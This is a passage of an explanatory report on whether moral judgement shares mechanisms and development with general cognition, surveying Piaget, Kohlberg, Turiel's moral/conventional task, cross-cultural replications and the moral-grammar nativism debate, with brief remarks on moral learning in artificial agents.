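# Whether morality and cognition form a continuum, and whether moral learning can be built into artificial agents

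## What does it mean for morality and cognition to form a continuum?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people think about right and wrong with the same mental abilities they use for everything else. On one view, moral judgement grows out of general abilities to learn, work out causes and understand other people, and it differs from other thinking mainly in its subject matter. On the opposing view, morality involves a dedicated mental faculty, a separate domain of knowledge, or a source of motivation that general intelligence does not supply. This old dispute about human beings now has practical importance, because engineers who want machines to learn morality need to know whether general learning methods could be enough.

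The view that morality is continuous with other thinking has no settled name. In this report, "continuum thesis" means the claim that moral and non-moral thinking share processes of learning and development, and differ by degree or subject matter rather than by mechanism. "Separation view" means any position opposed to it.

According to *Moral Development* (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026), most definitions of morality centre on how people ought to treat each other. They focus on welfare, rights, justice and fairness, and on the reasoning, emotions and actions that reflect those concerns. A moral judgement assesses an act, a person or a rule as right, wrong, good or bad. A person has moral motivation when such considerations move them to act, which takes more than recognising them.

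### A broken cup

A girl comes into the kitchen and finds her brother standing over the pieces of her favourite cup. Before she can decide whether he did anything wrong, she has to answer several questions, most of which are not specifically moral. She needs causal reasoning to work out whether his elbow or the cat knocked the cup off the table. She needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend, to judge whether he knew the cup was there and wanted it to break. To decide whether he could have been more careful, she has to imagine a course of events that never happened.

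Children learn early to infer other people's intentions, and they use this ability on all sorts of problems. The philosopher Railton (2017) collects some of the evidence in *Moral Learning*. By 12 months, infants reliably distinguish an adult who is unable to do something from one who is unwilling, and by 16 to 18 months they appear able to infer the intention behind an action even when it fails. A child can use these abilities to get a toy or to assign blame. Moral judgements change when intention is ignored. In a textbook example from SUNY Cortland's teaching page *Piaget*, a child at an early stage of moral development thinks that someone who breaks three cups by accident deserves more punishment than someone who breaks one on purpose.

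The girl may know that her brother threw the cup deliberately and that she has lost something she cared about. It takes a further step to conclude that he acted wrongly, and another to act on that conclusion. Most of the dispute concerns these two steps.

People also do not always establish the facts before reaching a moral verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a well-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Participants read about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit and says he does not care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants thought the chairman had brought about the harm intentionally; when it helped, 77% thought he had not brought about the benefit intentionally. One plausible explanation is that people sometimes judge an act morally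 first, and that this judgement affects whether they see it as intentional. If so, moral and factual judgements influence each other, and the moral part of the girl's thinking is hard to separate from the rest. That fits poorly with a theory in which an isolated moral unit receives established facts and returns a verdict, although it leaves open where the moral contribution comes from.

### Four claims under one name

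A process that handles many kinds of problem is usually called *domain-general*, and one dedicated to a single kind is called *domain-specific*. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, connects this distinction with a long history of attempts to divide the mind into faculties. In the older scheme, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, the same faculty of judgement handles both geology and politics. Franz Joseph Gall, writing at the end of the eighteenth century, divided the mind by subject, with one faculty for music and another for mathematics, and a moral faculty would be of this kind.

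Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, argue that a mechanism can be domain-specific, meaning specialised for a subject, in the input it accepts, the way it processes that input, or the output it produces, and that any one of these is enough. They also argue that specificity comes in degrees, and that the degree depends on how many distinct subjects a mechanism deals with, however large each subject is. For example, they compare a mechanism that acquires only moral norms with one that acquires norms of every sort, including rules about talking in the cinema, without telling them apart. By their count the second mechanism is no more general than the first, because it still has a single subject, norms. Evidence for a mechanism that learns all kinds of norms would therefore refute the idea of a purely moral faculty without showing that morality depends on fully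 general thinking.

"Continuum" can also cover at least four different claims, and each has its own rival.

| What is shared | Continuum thesis | Separation view |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | People reach moral verdicts by the processes they use on other problems | A dedicated faculty produces moral verdicts |
| Development | Moral understanding grows with other kinds of understanding and depends on them | Moral understanding starts from innate moral content or keeps its own timetable |
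| Standards of inquiry | Moral questions answer to many of the standards that govern factual ones | Morality is autonomous, and no finding about the world can correct a moral conclusion |
| Motivation | The ordinary processes that make people care about outcomes also make them care about right and wrong | Moral motivation has its own source, which general intelligence does not supply |

### Morality and vehicles

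Greene (2014), in *The rise of moral cognition*, gives the best-known statement of the claim about mechanisms. He compares morality to vehicles. Motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because they do the same job, even though a motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower and a sailboat more like a kite. Greene thinks moral thoughts and feelings also share a job, which is to promote and sustain cooperation. For example, people punish themselves with guilt and reward others with gratitude. These thoughts and feelings depend on the brain's general capacities for learning from experience, representing value, tracking other people's mental states, imagining distant events, reasoning and resisting impulses.

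Greene claims that general processes do the central work of moral evaluation as well as supporting work such as vision. Anyone reading about a moral dilemma needs a visual cortex, and nobody would count that as evidence about morality. He also points out that the claim about cooperation is logically independent of the claim about machinery, since morality could consist of general processes unified by some other function. He concedes that morality could rely on general processes and still include a distinctively moral one, which researchers could rule out only by searching the moral mind exhaustively.

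Theorists such as John Mikhail and Marc Hauser take the other side, modelling moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's account of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the capacity for moral judgement is innate, as are some basic constraints on what a morality can contain, and that culture determines which morality develops within those limits. The camps are not always easy to tell apart. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), a paper on evaluating moral cognition in artificial agents, cites a 2001 study led by Greene on the domain-specific side and a 2010 paper he co-wrote on the domain-general side. Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) take an intermediate position in *Moral Learning*. They review research that borrows its formal methods from the study of learning in other domains, but conclude that learning and deciding in the moral domain sometimes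 involve specialised cognitive systems.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) applies Herbert Simon's notion of bounded rationality to moral problems. Simon's idea is that real decision-makers have limited resources for thinking. The paper describes a moral problem by its breadth, meaning the range of beings whose interests count, and its depth, meaning the amount of inference needed to evaluate how those beings affect each other. A finite agent has to trade one against the other. On this view, ethical theories are efficient strategies for different demands of breadth and depth rather than competing accounts of moral truth. The framework places moral problems under the same resource limits as other hard problems, but it is not evidence about which processes people use to solve them.

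### Growing up together

Neither the claim about development nor the claim about mechanisms implies the other. Two separate faculties could develop together because one provides input to the other, and a single mechanism could learn to solve physical problems years before moral ones. Dahl and Srinivasan describe moral development as dependent on social, emotional and cognitive development, including theory of mind. Learning facts also changes moral views. As young people come to understand the structural sources of inequality, they tend to support economic redistribution more. Nativists, who hold that people are born with knowledge or mechanisms specific to morality, can accept much of this, but they think experience elaborates an innate moral sense.

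In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wrote that reciprocity imposes itself on practical reason just as logical principles "impose themselves morally on theoretical reason". The word "morally" makes the comparison run both ways, since it implies that consistency is a kind of duty in thinking, as fairness is in dealing with others. Piaget described both as norms towards which reason tends as it becomes more refined, not as innate ideas. He added that, for the psychologist, such a norm exists only as an equilibrium that actual behaviour approaches.

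Piaget's example is revenge. A child begins by returning exactly the blows he receives. With practice he comes to prefer conduct that both sides could keep up indefinitely, and he puts forgiveness above revenge because, as one boy explained, "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget likened this to the way the principle of contradiction leads a thinker to clean up his initial definitions. The analogy is suggestive, but it concerns norms and how people come to accept them, and it does not establish that one mental process handles both moral and logical thinking. Piaget also held that cooperation between equals was decisive in moral growth, so on his account a clever child brought up without companions would not reach justice by reasoning alone.

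### Standards of inquiry

Both camps trace back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, written in the 1730s, he asked how people get from particular, fleeting sensations to general, lasting beliefs. As Railton reads him, Hume thought this problem arose for causal and moral beliefs alike, since both go beyond the evidence for them. Someone who has seen fire burn a few times expects the next fire to burn, and someone who has seen cruelty do harm condemns cruelty in general. Hume's answer in both cases was that the imagination projects patterns from past experience onto new cases, and that experience then corrects the projection. Innate ideas would not solve the problem, because a person born with a moral rule would still have to work out which situations it applied to, and if that took another rule, the regress would never end.

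The same book contains the famous warning that no statement about what *is* the case by itself implies what *ought* to be. This is compatible with the parallel between moral and causal belief, because the parallel concerns how people come to hold moral beliefs, while the warning concerns what could justify them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers use the is/ought distinction to argue that the psychology of moral judgement has no bearing on how anyone should live. Others argue that moral deliberation is essentially first-personal, a matter of deciding what *I* should do, so no third-person finding can correct it. Both arguments are compatible with everything Greene says about the brain.

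The is/ought distinction also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to study moral learning. In a broad sense the phrase means acquiring or revising moral concepts, judgements or motives through experience, including ones that the learner's community does not hold. But "learning" implies success, and it seems that a researcher would have to know the correct morality before deciding who had learned it. Railton's way round this is to use criteria that rival moral theories have in common. Moral thinking, as he characterises it, is

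- impartial;
- general;
- consistent, or more broadly coherent;
- independent of appeals to special authority;
- a guide to thought and action;
- concerned in its own right with harm and benefit to those affected.

Science shares the first five features. Scientists must also treat like cases alike and give evidence that others could examine, and they are also trying to settle what to believe and do. Only the concern with harm and benefit is specific to morality. Railton claims only that harm is not part of the evidence for a scientific conclusion, not that scientists are indifferent to it.

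Some children in families that eat meat become vegetarians from about the age of six. Asked why, they cite the suffering of animals more often than children from vegetarian families do. Their concern extends beyond their own group, does not depend on their parents' authority, and guides what they eat. Under Railton's criteria, this counts as moral learning whether or not eating meat is wrong.

The criteria are not entirely neutral, however. Many people regard obedience to God or respect for elders as a moral matter in itself, which is hard to reconcile with independence from special authority. The overlap with science is also looser in how findings guide action, where two inquiries can differ even if they share every rule of evidence. A scientific finding guides action when combined with some goal the person already has. When Railton later applies his criteria to infants, he requires harms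 and benefits to guide action *non-instrumentally*, so that the child cares about another's pain for its own sake.

### Being moved by the answer

This is why someone can accept shared mechanisms and reject shared motivation. Suppose the girl in the kitchen has a cousin who reads people extremely well. He can tell whether the cup was broken by accident, predict who will be upset, and say correctly which acts others will call wrong. He uses these skills to decide whom to blame for the things he breaks himself. His cognitive processes are ordinary and his reasoning is sound, but he does not care about right and wrong. If such a person is possible, then general intelligence can supply moral judgements without supplying the wish to act on them. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, extends this point to all agents.

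In one useful sense, moral competence is the ability to detect morally relevant features and respond to them for the right reasons, in new cases as well as familiar ones. The cousin also lacks this competence, because he detects the features but responds to them for the wrong reasons.

Defenders of shared motivation usually look to empathy. Immanuel Kant denied that sympathy is morally relevant, and Railton traces this to a psychological theory that sympathetic people act to relieve their own discomfort. Hume thought sympathy is directly concerned with the other person's suffering. He argued that people feel satisfaction after helping a stranger only because they already wanted the stranger's suffering to end. He also thought that the act of imagination involved in sympathy makes a person's own future vivid to her. On this view, prudence and concern for others have a common root, and morality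 needs no special motive.

Psychologists now distinguish *empathic distress*, which is being upset by another's pain, from *empathic concern*, which is wanting to relieve it. In adults who witness pain, a response resembling distress appears within 60 to 400 milliseconds, and responses associated with taking another's perspective follow at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. Railton suggests that the distress works as an alarm that turns attention towards the sufferer. The timing fits his suggestion without proving it. Differences between people provide better evidence. Those more disposed to distress than to concern are more likely to withdraw when helping requires sacrifice. Leaving is an easy way to relieve distress, so the people who stay and help seem to have some other motive. This does not settle whether general learning produces that motive or only builds on an inborn disposition, and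 Railton acknowledges that the mechanisms behind infants' early concern for others are unknown.

### What evidence would count

Researchers can test the continuum thesis by looking for *common mechanisms*. Evidence that the same process operates in moral and non-moral tasks supports the thesis, while evidence that people handle moral problems in ways their general abilities cannot explain counts against it. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, cites neural pathways that track intentions or weigh options in moral judgement and appear to do the same outside it. He also observes that brain data reveal very little about the content of a thought. Recordings from someone considering a runaway trolley, for example, contain nothing recognisable as a trolley. Researchers could therefore miss a specialisation in content.

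Leda Cosmides and John Tooby offer contrary evidence. Most people make predictable mistakes when they check whether an abstract rule linking numbers and colours holds, but they do better at spotting violations of a rule against under-age drinking. Cosmides and Tooby infer an evolved capacity for moral judgement. But a minimum drinking age is a social regulation, and according to Margolis and Laurence, the result would at most suggest a mechanism for social rules, which cover much besides morality.

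*Order of development* is a further test. If judging intentions in moral cases depends on theory of mind, children should not be able to make these judgments before they can represent intentions at all. A moral distinction that appeared before every ability it supposedly rests on would favour the view that morality and cognition are separate. The order is hard to measure, because children's implicit grasp of another person's false belief can develop months or years before they can answer questions about it correctly, as Railton notes. An apparent gap between moral and non-moral understanding may therefore only reflect the difference between a task that tracks where children look and one that requires a verbal answer.

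Some people *lose one capacity and keep another*. Samuels includes characteristic breakdowns among the marks the philosopher Jerry Fodor used to identify specialised mental modules. A patient who lost moral judgement but kept all other reasoning would be strong evidence of specialisation in the adult mind. This would not be evidence that the specialisation was inborn, because experience can also build specialised systems. Margolis and Laurence, for example, count chess expertise as domain-specific.

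Railton discusses clinical cases in which people on the psychopathy spectrum have trouble learning from unpleasant outcomes, so they fail to avoid behaviour that harms themselves as well as others. He suggests that psychopathy may be a learning disorder to a greater extent than is now recognised. Dementia affecting the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, can sharply reduce both moral sensitivity and ordinary prudence, as would be expected if the two depend on shared mechanisms. Yet the same patients may show no change in their beliefs about what is right, which suggests that people can still make moral judgements after they stop being moved by them.

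## Does children's moral judgement develop together with their thinking?

Since the 1930s, psychologists have found many signs that children's moral judgement changes as their general thinking does. But they have also found that children of three or four already treat hitting as a different kind of wrong from breaking a school rule, which seems to be evidence against such a link.

### Marbles and broken cups

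Piaget began by asking Swiss boys how they played marbles, where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. The youngest followed the rules loosely but thought of them as sacred and handed down by adults. By about ten, boys followed the rules more carefully and thought players could change them if everyone agreed.

The textbook example of the three cups comes from pairs of stories that Piaget told children. In the best-known pair, one boy opens a door and knocks over fifteen cups that he could not have known were behind it, while another breaks one cup as he reaches for forbidden jam. Children who judged by the damage called the first boy naughtier, and they were about seven on average. Those who judged by intention were about nine, although many children gave both kinds of answer.

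Piaget explained these changes partly by children's growing ability to see things from another point of view, and partly by cooperation between equals, who have to work out terms that both can accept. Carpendale, Parnell and Wallbridge (2021) defend a modern version of this view in *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development*. They argue that children first learn in practice how to get along with each other, and only later put what they have learned into words. On this view, moral norms do not exist in advance, either in the genes or in a culture that children simply copy.

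Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024) point out in *Development of Moral Cognition* that critics have faulted Piaget mainly for underestimating very young children and for testing a narrow range of children. Another weakness is that the cup stories varied damage and intention at the same time, so a child who blamed the clumsy boy may have understood his intention but given more weight to the fifteen broken cups.

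### Accidents and intentions

Later researchers tested more directly whether blame depends on theory of mind. In 2011 Melanie Killen and colleagues studied 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half. The children took a standard false-belief task, which checks whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. They also heard a story about a child who, while helping to tidy up, throws away a bag without knowing that it holds a classmate's cupcake. Children who failed the false-belief task were more likely to say that the helper had meant harm and to give moral reasons for blaming the helper. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to accept punishment for the helper.

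These children were already concerned about harm, but many of them misjudged what the helper knew. The continuum thesis predicts this kind of mistake. However, the study does not show that theory of mind itself produces judgements of blame. It may only supply information to another process that does.

In a 2013 study, Fiery Cushman and colleagues told children between four and eight stories about accidental harm, in which someone means well but causes damage, and attempted harm, in which someone means to do damage but fails. They asked separately how naughty the person was and whether the person deserved punishment. Children began to rely on intention earlier when judging naughtiness than when judging punishment, and the first change appeared to drive the second. A general improvement in theory of mind does not easily explain this gap, because a child who understands an intention well enough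 to judge naughtiness could also use it to decide on punishment. Cushman and colleagues concluded that children reorganise their moral concepts as well as getting better at reading minds. This is evidence against the simplest version of the continuum thesis, in which moral judgement improves only because the general abilities it depends on improve. It leaves open whether children reorganise their moral concepts by a special process or in the same way as they revise other concepts.

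### Kohlberg's six stages

Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach into adolescence and adulthood. He presented people with moral dilemmas. In the most famous, a man named Heinz cannot afford the only drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug, and he sorted these reasons into six stages, grouped into three levels.

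| Level | Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair exchanges |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of family and friends |
| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and upholding the law |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Respecting basic rights and rules that people could agree to |
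| Post-conventional | 6 | Following universal principles of justice |

According to the Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Universal Morality*, Kohlberg placed the first of his three levels of moral development before age nine and the second in early adolescence, and thought that few people fully reach the third.

Kohlberg tied the moral stages to Piaget's stages of logical thinking. In Piaget's scheme, children start to reason systematically about concrete objects and events at about seven. From about eleven they start to reason about hypothetical possibilities, an ability Piaget called formal operations. Kohlberg held that people limited to concrete reasoning could get no further than moral stage 2, and those with only partly developed formal reasoning no further than stage 4. But he called each cognitive stage *necessary but not sufficient* for the matching moral stage, observing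 that many adults can reason formally while only a small minority of them use the principled moral reasoning of stages 5 and 6.

If he was right, everyone who had reached the moral stage should also have reached the cognitive one, and some people should have reached only the cognitive one. Lawrence Walker tested this in 1980 with American children in the fourth to seventh grades. He measured their logical thinking, their ability to take other people's perspectives and their moral reasoning, and found the predicted pattern. He then briefly exposed children who reasoned at moral stage 2 to arguments from stage 3. The children who advanced were those who already had the beginnings of formal operations and the matching level of perspective-taking.

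The first half of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who pass the harder of two tests will usually pass the easier one too, even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. If the logic test were simply easier than the moral one, logical thinking would look like a prerequisite for moral judgement even if it weren't. The training result is more convincing because it concerns which children changed, but the children who were ready to advance may also have differed from the others in age or attention.

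Some of the link between moral stage and abstract thinking is true by definition, because Kohlberg's scoring requires more general and consistent principles at the higher stages. Philosophers also objected that he had built a preference for one moral theory into his research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* recounts their irritation that Kant's ethics appeared to receive empirical support while utilitarianism and other rivals did not. A thoughtful utilitarian might score below an equally intelligent Kantian without being less mature.

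### How closely does intelligence track moral reasoning?

If general thinking drives moral development, more intelligent children would probably reason about morality in more advanced ways. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, describes contradictory results and gives no overall correlation. Many of the studies that found a link had serious flaws.

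The oldest paper in the review, by Wiggam, claimed that brighter children had better moral character. Wiggam did not identify the tests of honesty, willpower and self-control it used, or give evidence that they were reliable. Several later researchers compared "gifted" children with others and treated giftedness as intelligence, without specifying what kind of gift they meant. In a Spanish study from 2022, 21 children with high intellectual ability showed greater ethical sensitivity than 23 typical children. The only measure of their ability was an unspecified professional's judgement, and the 44 children were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach.

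Some findings suggest that intelligence cannot replace experience. In 1956 Shumsky found that highly intelligent children scored higher than children of the same age with average intelligence on two of Piaget's themes, responsibility and the meaning of rules. But on both themes, older children of average intelligence did better than younger children of high intelligence. In 1993 Narvaez found that students with high academic ability tended to score higher on a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages, but ability did not consistently predict their scores. This is roughly what one would expect if ability were necessary but not sufficient for a high score.

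The review describes in detail a 2016 study by Beißert and Hasselhorn, who tested 129 German children aged between six years four months and eight years ten months. About half came from enrichment programmes for gifted children. The children took three parts of a standard intelligence test that measure inductive reasoning, which here means reasoning about rules and relations. They also heard four picture stories about stealing sweets, hiding someone's property, refusing to share and picking on another child, and explained how the wrongdoer would feel and why. Their intelligence scores were unrelated to their moral reasoning and to the emotions they attributed to the wrongdoers. The reviewers criticise this study too, because some children were interviewed at home and others at school, and because inductive reasoning is only one part of intelligence. Even so, the study measured intelligence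 better than many of those that had found a link.

Neither a strong correlation nor a weak one would settle the question of mechanism. Between the ages of four and twelve, children's foot size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Comparing children of the same age removes that problem but not others. Articulate children do well both in Kohlberg's interviews and on many intelligence tests, and a talkative home could improve both scores. Separate abilities can also develop together when one contributes to the other, as theory of mind may contribute to judgements of blame. If nearly all seven-year-olds can explain what is wrong with stealing sweets, their answers may vary too little to correlate with intelligence, which could account for the missing correlation in the German study.

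### Hitting and pyjamas

Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, argued that children understand morality and social convention as separate domains from early on. He thought that both Kohlberg and Piaget had overlooked this distinction, since on their accounts a small child sees all rules as commands backed by adults. With Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others, he developed the idea into social domain theory, which includes a third domain for matters of personal choice. Forbes and colleagues describe these domains as emerging side by side rather than in a sequence of stages.

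The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test Turiel used to tell which kind of judgement a child was making, now known as the moral/conventional task. A child hears about someone breaking a familiar rule, for example by hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school, and says whether it was wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. Finally, the child explains why. Researchers count the judgement as moral if the child says the act would be wrong whatever the authorities permit and wherever it happens, and as conventional if the child says permission or a change of place would make it acceptable.

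Dozens of studies in the 1970s and 1980s gave the results Turiel expected. By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children said that hitting or stealing was wrong regardless of the rules, usually because someone got hurt. They said chewing gum in class was wrong only if a rule forbade it. Dahl and Srinivasan consider this well established and write that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even when adults have given permission. Older children go further and resist an authority that demands harm. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a study by Creane in which 82% of seven- and eight-year-olds approved of deceiving a teacher who had ordered one pupil to hurt another, but none approved of deceiving a teacher who had ordered pupils not to hurt anyone.

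Turiel's findings are hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's first stage, in which children see wrongness as little more than the likelihood of punishment. The difference may arise because Kohlberg asked children to justify their answers to a complicated dilemma, while Turiel asked short questions about events they knew from the playground.

### Does the task pick out morality?

Critics have disputed the claim that the answers reliably fall into two groups. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, judged it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, and gave answers that looked moral. Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the disagreement was about facts. The Indian participants believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her husband's spirit, so to them the meal was harmful.

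Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. They interviewed people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, using stories such as one about a family that eats its dead pet dog. Poorer participants in all three cities often called such acts morally wrong while agreeing that nobody was harmed. Haidt's questions differed from Turiel's, which weakened the comparison. More recent studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used questions much closer to Turiel's and again found that participants gave moral-style answers about acts they called harmless.

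In *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, Kelly and Stich (2008) raise the opposite objection, that people sometimes treat rules against harm like conventions. They point out that researchers had nearly always used "schoolyard" examples, even when testing imprisoned murderers. They and three colleagues ran an online study in which 8% of participants said it was acceptable for a teacher to spank a disruptive boy when the law and the principal forbade spanking, and 48% said so when both allowed it. In another example, 52% accepted an officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes on a ship 300 years ago, and 6% accepted it on a modern ship.

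These large shifts show that judgements about harm can depend on rules and on historical period. But both examples concern punishment, which many people think an authority may sometimes inflict, whereas the classic examples involve unprovoked harm. Permission to spank could change whether someone thinks the teacher has the right to punish, even if they don't see harm itself as a matter of convention. Other researchers have challenged the study's methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unresolved.

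### Four countries, then one again

Culture is a further difficulty, because a breach of convention that is harmless in one country may be serious in another. Haleh Yazdi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and South Korea. The moral examples were hitting, name-calling and tearing up another child's drawing. The conventional examples included wearing a bathing suit to school and calling a teacher by their first name.

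Canadian children clearly distinguished moral from conventional breaches. They rated the moral ones as worse and were less willing to excuse them in a faraway country, if there was no rule against them, or if everyone was doing it. Indian children did not distinguish between the two in any of those three situations. Korean children did so only in the third, and they rated using a teacher's first name as almost as bad as the scale allowed. Iranian children rated moral and conventional breaches about equally bad.

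The researchers then returned to Iran, where wearing a bathing suit to school could have legal consequences. After consulting local people, they added breaches of Iranian manners with no religious or legal weight, such as turning one's back on an elder or wearing house slippers to a party. They tested 63 children aged five to fourteen. This time the children rated the new breaches as more acceptable than the moral ones and were more willing to excuse them in every circumstance. They judged religious breaches, such as joking during prayer, to be as bad as moral ones, but more acceptable in a faraway country or where no rule forbade them.

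Iranian children do distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and the first result depended largely on the choice of examples. The second study used an older age range and examples picked for the purpose, so it cannot show that the distinction is equally strong everywhere. Its results also don't divide neatly into two domains, because the religious breaches were as serious as moral wrongs but depended on place and rules, as conventions do.

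### Does a separate domain need a separate mechanism?

Social domain theorists describe separate bodies of knowledge but say little about the mental mechanisms behind them. Kelly and Stich describe what those mechanisms might be if the domains were parts of the mind. One component would store rules about harm, justice and rights, marked as holding everywhere and not depending on authority. Another would store all other rules, marked as local and changeable. Kelly and Stich reject this model because people's answers do not group together as it would require.

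Their preferred alternative, which Stich developed with Chandra Sripada, consists of an innate mechanism that picks up the norms of the surrounding community and another that makes people want to obey them and punish violators. The norms can concern food or burial as easily as harm. This is not a general learning system either. Margolis and Laurence count this kind of norm-learning mechanism as specialised, although it is not specifically moral, and the motivation it supplies does not come from general intelligence.

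Children can also come to distinguish two kinds of rule by using the same reasoning for both. Suppose a child asks of any rule what would happen if it did not exist. Wearing pyjamas would do no damage without the rule against it, but hitting would still make the victim cry. The child reaches different answers because the facts differ. Turiel's explanation is similar. A child who sees another pushed off a swing compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, draws on her own experience of pain, and concludes that people should not do such things.

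The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation does not say why the child prefers the outcome in which the *other* child is unharmed, or how she gets from that preference to a conclusion about what people ought to do. Shaun Nichols uses emotion to fill the gap. He thinks children learn rules of all kinds from other people, and those that forbid upsetting acts acquire a special status. He found that people treated a disgusting breach of manners, a dinner guest spitting into his own water glass before drinking from it, much like a moral wrong, even if the host allowed it. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting affected other guests badly, and those who did were more likely to think the host's permission made no difference. Royzman and colleagues suggest that humans have an inborn prohibition on harming others,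 which gives certain learned rules their special authority.

A distinction that appears early and is widespread is not necessarily innate. Carpendale and colleagues compare moral development to a forest in the Pacific Northwest, which tends to end up as red cedar and Douglas fir without any plan for that outcome. Nearly all children get hurt, hurt others and see the reaction, so similar experience could produce similar moral knowledge. General learning might even build a specialised mechanism for norms, much as it builds expertise in chess. *Intelligence and Moral Development* discusses at length the work of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people inherit powerful all-purpose processes for learning and memory, and that growing up among other people turns these into specialised "cognitive gadgets", including one for thinking about norms.

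### After early childhood

Simple moral judgements change little after the preschool years, and most of the later development concerns cases in which considerations conflict. In *Moral Cognition in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley describe a 2017 study by Nucci, Turiel and Roded about hitting, keeping dropped money and helping someone in pain. Participants of all ages agreed about unprovoked hitting. When a moral demand conflicted with other interests, for example when a boy might lose his place in a team by helping an injured boy, eight-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds mostly favoured the moral choice, while those between ten and fourteen were less sure. Nucci and colleagues think the younger adolescents had begun to notice complications that eight-year-olds miss, but could not yet weigh them systematically. If so, moral judgement can become less firm for a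 few years as thinking improves, before becoming more discerning.

Dahl and Srinivasan name three sources of change in moral judgement: new concerns, a better ability to coordinate competing considerations, and new knowledge about the world. The second and third are plainly connected with general thinking. New concerns, such as political rights or divine commands, are harder to classify, because a child has to come to care about them as well as understand them. Researchers still disagree about how much reasons or emotions drive moral judgement as it develops. Those who study children and adolescents have given reasoning a central role, while leading researchers on infants and adults have treated it as peripheral. Dahl and Srinivasan suggest resolving this by studying emotional reactions and reasoning together from childhood to adulthood.

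## Are humans born with a separate moral faculty?

Most children can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by about age three. Moral nativists doubt that three years of ordinary experience would be enough to learn the difference, and many of them think humans are born with a mental faculty devoted to morality. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser made the most detailed argument for such a faculty, basing it on Chomsky's theory of language.

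### Grammar and morals

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child might conclude that the first "is" always moves. With "The dog that is barking is hungry", that rule would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although nobody tells them that the correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence rather than the order of its words. Chomsky concluded that humans have an inborn *universal grammar*, which restricts the kinds of language a child will consider. The child then only has to use experience to select among the languages that remain.

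Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) extended the comparison to morality in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*. As Mikhail and Hauser developed it, the argument runs like this:

1. People quickly judge moral cases they have never met before. They cannot be recalling old verdicts, so they must be applying general principles.
2. They often cannot say what the principles are, so they probably did not learn them as explicit rules.
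3. Children follow the principles at an age when they have had too little instruction to work them out by general learning.
4. Some of the principles, or some limits on which principles a child can learn, must therefore be inborn and specific to morality.

Linguists call this an argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, meaning that the learner's evidence is too poor to explain what the learner knows.

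Much of the support for the argument comes from people's judgments about stories in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In a large online study that Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues published in 2007, 85% of participants thought a passenger could permissibly turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Only 12% thought a bystander could permissibly push a man into the trolley's path to stop it. Both acts kill one person and save five. Mikhail's explanation is that people distinguish between harm that serves as a means, like the death of the man who stops the trolley, and harm that is only a side effect, like the death on the side track.

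A year earlier, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser had asked people to justify judgements of this kind. Participants often mentioned the difference between doing harm and letting it happen, or that one person had touched another. They rarely mentioned the difference between harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect, although it had influenced their judgements.

People seem to follow at least one moral principle that they cannot easily state. But fast judgements by unspoken principles are typical of skills, including learned ones. For example, people can tell when a stranger is standing too close without being able to state the rule, which they must have learned, because the acceptable distance varies between countries. The case for an inborn faculty therefore depends on how much children could have learned.

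### How much do children hear?

In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz accepts that a good poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would make a very strong case for nativism, but he denies that anyone has produced one. The philosopher Susan Dwyer had based such an argument on the moral/conventional distinction, on the grounds that parents never explain it. Prinz replies that parents show the distinction through their behaviour, citing studies which find that parents of three-year-olds already respond differently to the two kinds of misbehaviour. Other children also respond differently. They may tease a child who comes to school in pyjamas, but they get angry at one who starts fights.

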